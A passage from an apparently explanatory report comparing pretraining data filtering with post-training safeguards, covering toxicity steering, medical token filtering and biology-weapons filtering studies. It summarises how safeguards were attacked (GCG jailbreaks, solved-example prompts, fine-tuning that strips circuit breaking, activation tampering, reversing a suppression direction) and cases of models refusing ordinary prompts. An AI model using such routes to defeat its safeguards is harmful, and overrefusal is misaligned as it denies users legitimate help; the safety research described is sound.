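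### How well the result holds up

The lowest toxicity scores are also the least useful. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's ToxiGen score down to 2.63 but raised its loss to 3.23. At a loss of 2.62, a model is roughly as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. At 3.23, it is choosing among 25, and it has trouble writing anything coherent, including toxic text.

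Stronger steering does more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer than comparing them at the same strength. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, scoring 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scores 19.82 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two settings give 14.28 for the 4chan model and 13.33 for the clean one, so the 4chan model no longer has an advantage. With weaker steering, it does slightly better than the clean model, scoring 20.09 at a loss of 2.65 compared with 20.41 at 2.72. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which may be why steering worked so much better on ToxiGen prompts.

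Steering is also mostly a research technique. Developers rely more on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and on preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was hardly better than the clean one, with a ToxiGen score of 37.62 compared with 39.27. The gap was wider after direct preference optimization, a form of preference training. The clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model 27.45, and on RealToxicityPrompts the clean model scored 29.67 and the 4chan model 13.02. The two models' losses were almost the same (2.71 and 2.73).

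This is probably the paper's most valuable result for the case for exposure, because the method is widely used and the model stays fluent. However, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences about answers that isn't specific to toxicity. Lee and colleagues had used pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and training like that might have helped the clean model considerably more.

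Li and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the models with GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. On 200 requests, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the unsteered clean model and 82 percent against the unsteered 4chan model. Under strong steering, those rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. The difference between the two steered models is about 1.5 standard errors if one treats the samples as independent, so it could easily be chance. The steered 4chan model also had a loss of 3.23, so it may sometimes have failed to comply because it couldn't write a usable answer.

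Another weakness is that the 4chan models were trained on more text, because Li and colleagues added the forum posts to a fixed amount of C4. They compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where 4chan text made little difference. A tenth more text probably can't explain why toxicity under weak steering fell by more than half. But 4chan posts also differ from C4's web pages in being informal conversation, full of slang and quarrels. Adding the same amount of polite conversation, such as posts from a gardening forum, would have shown whether the models benefited from the abusive content or would have benefited from any informal conversation.

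*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on a very small corpus. Deleting the toxic sentences, about 3 percent of the corpus, made the model significantly less biased. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. The toxic content itself seems to have mattered in that experiment, but the experiment measured bias, not how easily a developer can steer the model.

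Li and colleagues' explanation is also uncertain, since they measured entanglement only in the toy model. For the language models they relied on probe accuracy, and a probe can be very accurate even if its direction overlaps with that of another concept. They listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for a 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". This suggests that the direction still mixes abuse of a group with mention of the group, so using it to steer the model away from toxicity might make the model avoid the subject of Judaism.

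The clean model also had some knowledge of toxicity. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed a lot of text from a somewhat less filtered version of C4, and strong steering halved the clean model's ToxiGen score, so the model must have had some representation of toxicity to steer. The experiment therefore compares a little exposure to toxic text with a lot. It also uses one discussion board, /pol/, to represent all toxicity. A model could learn a lot about slurs and rants from that board without getting any better at recognizing polite contempt or an adult grooming a child.

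### Training a model against toxic words

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to stop models from learning toxic habits in the first place. Their method relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. For each token in the corpus, the researchers calculated its influence on toxic completions and subtracted its influence on harmless ones. The subtraction cancels out words like "the", which influence both. They then selected the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, up to 2 percent of the corpus, and trained the model to minimize:

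*L* = −Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

The first term rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, as in normal training. The second penalizes it for predicting the selected tokens. The selected tokens remain in the text, so the model still reads them as context for the tokens that follow.

Coalson and colleagues trained several small models on a billion tokens of web text, passing over it four times. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the score of the most toxic one on a scale from 0 to 1. For Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, the average score on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.585 after ordinary training. It fell to 0.437 with preference training, 0.375 when toxic documents were filtered out before training, and 0.118 with IF-Guide. Only RAD came close, at 0.162. It uses a second model to steer each word choice as the first model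 writes, and it beat IF-Guide on two other sets of prompts that contained very little toxic language.

IF-Guide also made the models less fluent. Pythia-1B's perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) rose from 18.7 to 22.2. This raised its loss by about 0.17, which is between the increases that weak and medium steering caused in Li and colleagues' 4chan model. Coalson and colleagues think fluency would drop less with more training text, but they lacked the resources to test this.

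In all four models that Coalson and colleagues trained from scratch, filtering worked better on RealToxicityPrompts than preference training an unfiltered model, even though the preference training used Lee and colleagues' toxic pairs. This seems to weaken the case for exposure, but the 4chan experiment made a different comparison, giving clean and toxic models the same preference training. Coalson and colleagues gave their filtered models none, so their study can't show whether those models would have gained less from it than the unfiltered ones did.

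IF-Guide also does not show that a model can be made safe by keeping it ignorant of toxicity. Coalson and colleagues describe their models as lacking toxic representations, and toxic words do stay very improbable throughout the models' layers. But they also computed a toxicity direction from the difference in average activations between toxic and non-toxic prompts, and steered the final layer along it. In the ordinary Pythia-1B, this moved the toxicity score gradually between 0.47 and 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, steering toward toxicity had no effect, while steering the opposite way raised the score to 1.0, the maximum. They concluded that the model had learned a direction that actively suppresses toxicity.

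A model that suppresses toxicity must in some sense be able to detect it, which fits the first premise of the case for exposure. But the experiment also illustrates why others prefer not to train models on toxic text, since anyone with access to the weights could reverse that direction and get a model more toxic than one without any safeguard.

The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers applied it after ordinary pretraining. It reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 in that case, compared with 4.2 to 5.5 when they applied it from the start, and it barely affected fluency. At least at this scale, a developer lost little by letting the model learn from toxic text first and training against it afterward, an approach close to the one Wu recommended in 2021.

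### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment on a larger model, or refuted it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closest to a larger test in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. They trained some models only on text that an automated judge had rated safe. For others, starting at various points in training, they added harmful material that they had rewritten, labeled or turned into refusals.

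Before post-training, the models that had seen only safe text were the most likely to continue harmful prompts. They were also easier to jailbreak with GCG than models that got the additional material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Sam and colleagues consider these results consistent with the 4chan experiment. The results suggest that a developer can filter out too much harmful text. But they don't show that a model needs to see raw abuse, because the harmful material came with explanations or warnings, and the models might have benefited just from seeing examples of refusal.

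Training on harmful text may also affect how long good behavior lasts. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained model with 1 billion weights and continued pretraining several copies on 500 million tokens each. One copy trained on ordinary web text, while another trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then gave both the same preference training on UltraFeedback, which lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24 in the harmful-text copy.

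A third copy was trained on prose about values and how AI models should behave, and it gained little or no protection. This suggests that a model needs training on concrete harmful cases and not only on statements of principle, although the critiques may have helped more than the scenarios. The protection appeared only when the safety text came at the end of pretraining, and it almost disappeared when that text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the training before it. So even if exposure helps, a small amount could have little effect in a very large training run.

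Two other papers from 2026 are less relevant to this question. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research as evidence that toxic pretraining text leads to safer models, but its own experiments tested documents about AI. Adding documents that describe well-behaved AI systems improved models more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages in a training corpus reduced GPT2-XL's probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. This agrees with the 4chan experiment, in which the clean model was also less toxic before steering.

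All of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and it is hard to predict how the results would change with scale. A larger network has more dimensions for keeping a rare concept separate. A larger corpus, even after filtering, contains more quoted and disguised abuse that could teach a model to recognize toxicity. Both differences would make deliberately added toxic text less useful. They would matter less for a subject that appears in very few documents, because a filter could remove nearly all of them. Rathi and Radford treat filtering out dangerous capabilities as a separate problem from filtering to shape a model's character, and the 4chan experiment is evidence only about the second.

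## Can a model refuse questions about a field it never learned?

If the case for exposure held for specialist knowledge, a model that had never learned any medicine would be bad at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could train only small models, which learn too little about weapons for filtering to make a measurable difference. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which they wanted the models to keep. A developer might similarly want to remove research on making viruses more transmissible without losing the rest of the life sciences.

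### Removing a field from the training text

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They defined medicine mostly by the topics in medical exams. The definition included symptoms, treatments, virology and human physiology, but left out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy.

They compared an unfiltered baseline with three kinds of filtering. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking works on single tokens. A small classifier labels each token by looking at the words on both sides of it, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The model then trains to minimize:

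*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), with *m*ₜ = 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others

Medical tokens don't count toward the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. As in Coalson and colleagues' method, the model still receives these tokens as context and may learn something about them that way. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

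The choice of method matters because medical words are scattered across the web, and only about 23 percent of pages contained none. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of pages, and about half of the tokens on those pages weren't medical. Document filtering therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical words. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. All the filtered versions of the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but about as well as the baseline on questions outside biology and medicine.

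### Recognizing medicine and refusing it

Rathi and Radford tested whether the filtered models could still recognize medicine by training a linear probe on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. Token filtering made the probe less accurate in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and overall the filtered models were only marginally worse than the baseline. However, the probe itself learned from about two million labeled tokens. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain the distinction, but the model might not use it when answering.

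Their other experiment was closer to what developers do. They took versions of the 1.8-billion-weight model that they had already trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse, in one sentence, health questions that people commonly type into search engines. The same fine-tuning taught the models to answer everyday instructions normally, using examples from a public dataset, Alpaca. Rathi and Radford then tested the models on new prompts from both sources and used another language model to judge which answers were refusals. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

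The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, while the loss-masking model refused slightly fewer of them than the baseline. Neither model refused notably more ordinary prompts. The document-filtered model generalized badly, refusing ordinary prompts almost as often as health questions.

In medicine, a model didn't need to learn the subject to refuse questions about it. The evidence that ignorance made refusal easier is weaker, because only token removal beat the unfiltered baseline. If the token-removal model refused twice as many questions as the baseline, the baseline refused at most about half, which is poor for a model trained to refuse them. The refusal training was probably light, and with more training, the unfiltered model might have caught up.

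The test prompts also came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, a setup that Wang and colleagues found misleading in their study of harm detectors. A model could have learned to recognize the style of a search query instead of medical content. Rathi and Radford chose Alpaca because its prompts are phrased much like the health questions, which makes this shortcut harder to use. Every model could use the same shortcuts, so the filtering probably explains the differences between them. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models would still refuse health questions worded unusually.

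The poor result for document filtering matters in practice because most research on filtering, including that of O'Brien and colleagues, filters whole documents. The result may depend partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary prompts and was only slightly worse than the baseline at refusing health questions.

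### Familiar and unfamiliar words

These results seem to contradict the experiments on toxicity, in which models that had read less toxic text were worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks are different. A model trained without medical text can refuse medical questions by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic sentences use words that a model has often seen in harmless contexts, so it can't recognize them this way.

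The parcel scam from earlier in the report is an extreme example. It consists of words like "parcel", "fee" and "midnight", which every model has read thousands of times. A model that refused whatever looked unfamiliar would write the scam message, but it might refuse to explain a rare tropical disease to a worried traveler.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) also supports the idea that language models represent whether they recognize something. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that signal whether it recognizes a person or thing named in the prompt. They found these directions in the pretrained version and tested them in the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made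 it invent facts about something it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the model already had. This agrees with the premise that post-training redirects existing representations, but this representation concerns the model's own knowledge, and a model can form it without reading anything harmful.

Refusing out of ignorance and refusing to avoid harm may still be partly different processes. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt was unanswerable, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and one was unsafe, such as a request for a real person's private number. The other two were versions of these that a model should answer. They tested three open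 models with 7 to 9 billion weights, along with copies they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal.

For each kind, they averaged the change in activations between the prompts a model should refuse and their answerable versions. The two average changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. Probes then showed how far the two kinds of refusal differ:

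| Trained to detect | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable prompts | Unanswerable prompts | 0.95–0.96 |
| Unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts | 0.82–0.86 |
| Unsafe prompts | Unanswerable prompts | 0.81–0.86 |
| Unanswerable prompts | Unsafe prompts | 0.58–0.63 |

Each probe chose between two options, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes detected unanswerable prompts more accurately than unsafe ones, as one would expect if recognizing unfamiliar material is easier. But a probe trained to detect unanswerable prompts was barely better than guessing at detecting unsafe ones. If a model's refusals work similarly, teaching it to decline what it doesn't know will do little to make it decline a harmful request that it understands. Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the two kinds of prompt may be less distinct in ordinary use.

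One of Rathi and Radford's results fits their explanation badly. The document-filtered model knew less medicine than the baseline and more than the token-removal model. If only unfamiliarity mattered, it should have been better at refusing than the baseline and worse than the token-removal model, but it was worse than both. Perhaps the medical words left on other pages made medicine half familiar, with no clear boundary for the model to learn. Token removal may also have worked for another reason. The unfiltered model could answer health questions well, and its chat training had encouraged it to answer whatever people asked. Refusal training had to overcome that habit, while the token-removal model could give few useful answers about medicine to begin with.

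### Rules within the missing field

A model that refuses unfamiliar material may be unable to tell one unfamiliar topic from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to separate neurology text from infectious disease text, using medical preprints from medRxiv. The models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were substantially worse than both the baseline and the document-filtered model at telling the two subjects apart.

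They ran this test only on models with 61 million weights, the smallest in the study. Token filtering also made models of that size worse at separating medical from other text, but this disadvantage shrank in larger models. The gap between subfields might narrow too, since a larger model could learn from ordinary news and biology pages that, for example, strokes involve the brain and measles involves infection.

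If the gap doesn't narrow, a developer can't set detailed rules within the field. Suppose the developer wants a model to explain how flu vaccines work but to refuse questions about making flu spread more easily. A model that has read about neither would have trouble learning the difference and would probably have to refuse both. Rathi and Radford consider this good enough for refusal, since the model only has to decline when it has no answer. How well it serves users depends on how many harmless questions the missing field contains. Losing all of medicine would seriously limit a general assistant, while losing a few laboratory techniques in virology would affect far fewer people.

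### When an ignorant model answers anyway

A model that never learned a field doesn't refuse questions about it by default. Before the refusal training, Rathi and Radford asked the chat models health questions and used another model to grade the answers for fluency, relevance and factual correctness. Compared with the baseline, token filtering made answers 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct and 3 to 4 times less likely to be relevant or fluent, though the paper gives somewhat different figures in different places. Document filtering had a milder effect. All the models did about equally well on ordinary instructions.

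One question asked how adults usually get botulism, the poisoning that badly canned beans can cause. The unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food and a bacterial toxin. The loss-masking model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The token-removal model described botulism as a result of cell division and then repeated itself. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the same model gave a step-by-step guide that recommended cleaning the lung regularly and keeping it out of sunlight.

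Few people would act on that advice. The document-filtered model's mistakes were easier to believe. It attributed botulism to foodborne bacteria such as Salmonella and Listeria, which cause food poisoning but not botulism. It described diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, as a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas. A model with partial knowledge can get the general subject right but important facts wrong, and a layperson would find those errors hard to notice. A larger model with the same gaps would probably write more convincingly.

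How a model responds to unfamiliar questions seems to depend largely on its fine-tuning. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models' invented answers tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. A model learns to answer confidently or to say "I don't know" depending on which response those examples contain. This could explain both the nonsense and the refusals in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Chat training taught the models the form of helpful advice, which they filled with likely words, while refusal training taught them to decline questions about the same unfamiliar subject.

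Developers can use this deliberately. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning, a method that finds questions a model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know". But the habit doesn't always carry over to new situations. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

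A model can also learn to refuse too readily. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares training methods on questions about real things and invented ones, such as concepts named with made-up words. A method called Recall Rewrite had the lowest precision, meaning that an unusually large share of its refusals were to questions the model should have answered.

### Is a wrong answer a safeguard?

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "incompetent compliance" for cases where a model tries to help with a harmful request but gets the content wrong. This has some appeal as a safeguard, because someone who follows useless instructions for a weapon will fail, and may lose weeks before finding out why. A test that counts every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack will therefore exaggerate the danger of an ignorant model. O'Brien and colleagues had their automated grader score how correct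 and specific each answer was, as well as whether the model had refused.

They also tried to produce incompetent compliance on purpose. They had a language model rewrite harmful answers so that the instructions remained plausible but would certainly fail, for example by changing the ingredients and steps for making a bomb. They then trained two models with 1.7 billion weights on the rewritten answers and tried to jailbreak them, but the training was largely ineffective as a defense.

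O'Brien and colleagues filtered the earlier training text of some models, then added papers full of false biology to the last stage of pretraining. They hoped to make the models' ignorance more durable, but the false papers often raised the models' scores on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They suspect that the papers made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which helped them guess the right answers to multiple-choice questions. False text like this would presumably also make the field's vocabulary more familiar, and so weaken the signal that Rathi and Radford think their models used to refuse.

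Confident wrong answers also endanger people who mean no harm, and they ask most of the questions. Suppose someone writes that the lid on a jar of home-canned beans is bulging, but that the beans must be safe because they smell fine. A model that has learned about botulism can explain that the toxin has no smell. A model that hasn't might confirm the mistake, and the best it can do is decline, which leaves the person's belief intact and doesn't explain what the danger is or how urgent it might be. If it declines, the response should make clear that the model lacks knowledge of the subject, because a vague refusal might suggest that the question was improper.

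A professional loses more, because doctors and biosafety officers often need to ask the questions that a developer wants the model to be unable to answer. They could paste the relevant documents into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, did well when the prompt included the abstract. But finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than advising an expert, and Rathi and Radford's smaller models almost always misused the medical terms they repeated from a question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could connect their models to a database of sensitive documents only when a trusted user is asking.

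## Which holds up better under attack, ignorance or trained refusal?

An attacker who gets a refusal or a useless answer can try other methods. In the parcel scam, the step that takes real knowledge is turning stolen card numbers into money. A scammer who wants help with this step might reword the question until a model answers it. With a copy of the weights, the scammer could fine-tune the model on text about card fraud. Fine-tuning it on harmless data might also work, because any further training can accidentally weaken a safeguard. The scammer could also paste a guide to card fraud into the prompt and ask the model for help following it.

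In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried all four routes, using biology instead of fraud. They compared ignorance with circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like refusal training, leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. They didn't test trained refusal directly, because their models were only pretrained, not trained to chat or refuse.

### Building the ignorant models

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion contained many more scientific papers and examples of following instructions. For the models trained on filtered data, the researchers used a little of the text twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

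O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list by having a language model pick out specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on biology relevant to weapons, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. Their strong filter deleted every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36 percent in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the last it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only 4.96 percent. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

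The keyword list was deliberately crude. In one test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The terms include "microcephaly" and "herpes simplex virus type 1", so the strong filter could easily have deleted a hospital's page about infections in newborns.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover biology that could be useful for work on biological weapons but is fairly harmless in itself, so the scores are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions were also easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers showed three other language models the answer options without the questions and removed the 405 questions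 that all three got right, leaving 868. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model never saw the options together and they checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Each answer scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
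| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored about 10 points above chance, which could come from leftover knowledge or guesswork. Unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain their lower scores, since extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by the same 2 points.

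O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent on the original test, so they were comparing a model with modest knowledge to models with very little. It is uncertain how far the results apply to current models, some of which outscore human experts on harder tests.

### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking trains a model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Let *h*₀ stand for the activations that a text originally produced in some layer, and *h* for the activations it produces after training. The method aims for:

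harmless text: *h* ≈ *h*₀

harmful text: cos(*h*, *h*₀) ≈ 0

The first condition keeps the model working normally on other subjects. The second turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. O'Brien and colleagues did this at six layers by training small sets of additional weights, called adapters. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an automated adversary disturbs the model's activations to bring back the unwanted behavior while the model is trained to resist. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

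A model trained to refuse can still process a harmful request normally before declining it, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing itself. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because an earlier comparison had found it the best available method for resisting tampering. If fine-tuning removes it quickly, ordinary refusals are unlikely to last much longer.

### Attacks through the prompt

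Neither safeguard was clearly better against adversarial prompts. In one attack, the researchers put 16 solved questions before the one they wanted answered. Circuit breaking resisted this attack better than filtering, although the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one. Sixteen examples can't teach a model a field of biology, but they may show it what a correct answer usually looks like. Filtering did better on average against GCG, the automated prompt search that Li and colleagues had also used. Models with both safeguards also withstood the solved examples.

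Prompts are also the usual way to get past a trained refusal, and an attacker can try many of them. If a model refuses a disguised request with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands *n* attempts with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that refuses 99 percent of the time would have only about a 37 percent chance of withstanding 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and good training can block many similar tricks at once.

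OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind on the company's most capable public model. Automated attackers adjusted their strategy over several turns of conversation, and the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in the actual product.

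The developer ran these tests on its own model, but they suggest that jailbreak results from 2023 to 2025 are a poor guide to how easily the best current models can be jailbroken. Better refusals weaken the case for ignorance as a defense against jailbreaks but don't eliminate it, because some jailbreaks will still succeed.

### Hostile and harmless fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights can teach a model what the filter kept from it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers, including those that the creators of WMDP-Bio had used to write its questions. The longest runs went through the papers twice, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. (In each step, the model reads 16 passages and its weights change slightly.)

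The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance. They compared the settings of ten earlier studies, none of which had run an attack longer than 3,000 steps. Existing safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

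The difference was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. An attacker therefore needs no biology papers to remove circuit breaking, and a company could remove it by accident when fine-tuning, as Jain and colleagues had warned. Their wrapper findings probably explain the difference, since a model that never learned the subject has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

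Filtering was weaker against a third kind of tampering, in which the attacker alters the model's activations but not its weights. This attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it didn't work when the researchers scored each answer separately, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant.

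How much protection 10,000 steps provide depends on what the attacker lacks, which is unlikely to be computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours on slightly older chips, over 400 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

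O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, so they suggest that good fine-tuning text could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. This estimate may be too high. The papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and part of the $200,000 must have gone into writing test questions that an attacker doesn't need. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect than these stand-ins, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

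Filtering also creates a risk, because it leaves the developer with a single collection of all the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release theirs.

### Supplying the missing information

A model's ignorance offers little protection when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. On the questions about biology abstracts mentioned earlier, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

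Circuit breaking did much better here. Models with this safeguard, filtered or not, resisted answering the questions even when the abstract in the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore make up for each other's main weakness, as long as the attacker uses only one method.

An attacker who has the weights can combine several attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology papers and also supplied the abstracts, every defense failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. Presumably the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts made up for the filtering. For an open-weight model, even the best combination of defenses in the study makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

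The false biology papers mentioned earlier didn't strengthen the models' ignorance much either. In one set, the errors were too subtle for a layperson to notice. In the other, a language model had radically rewritten the papers and filled them with high-school cell biology. Both sets made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, at least on multiple-choice questions, but neither convincingly improved on filtering alone.

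All these results come from short factual questions, and O'Brien and colleagues note that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. Their study shows that filtering made facts harder to recover, but not how much harder it would be to get useful help with a long laboratory project.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a weaker result from filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered documents and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

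At the threshold they preferred, accuracy on WMDP's weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose and code didn't drop significantly.

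The two studies used different models and questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues likely found a smaller effect partly because they chose a threshold that left every harmless ability intact, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may also reflect guesswork, since O'Brien and colleagues found that many WMDP-Bio questions were guessable.

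The experiment also shows that it is hard to predict whether a filter will work. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, sorted harmful from harmless documents better than the other candidates. But when the researchers had it double-check the small classifier's decisions, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real training text.

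Chen and colleagues didn't attack their filtered models. They list fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt as questions for future work, so their experiment is evidence that filtering reduces knowledge, but not that the reduction lasts. They don't say whether Anthropic uses the filter in its products.

### What developers relied on in 2026

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in 2025 and found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None gave precise details about what they had removed, how much they had removed, or whether the filtering had worked.

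OpenAI's public descriptions of GPT-6 Astra have much the same gap. The system card's section on data and training has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". For illegal content, the summary lists methods such as keyword rules and classifiers. It names no hazardous fields of knowledge and gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether Astra's training text included research on making viruses more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) partly credits the composition of the pretraining data for Astra's better behavior but doesn't explain what the company changed.

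OpenAI has said more about what it does after pretraining. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and to be stricter with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it uses classifiers as a further safeguard. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, with monitoring that can stop activity that appears unauthorized. Keeping a model ignorant of hacking would be hard, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing programs.

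Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion weights. Reflection filtered pornography and similar content out of the pretraining data and removed sensitive personal information. The report mentions filters for individual kinds of harm only as a plan for future models. One might expect more thorough filtering from an open-weight developer, since it can't rely on monitoring or restricted access.

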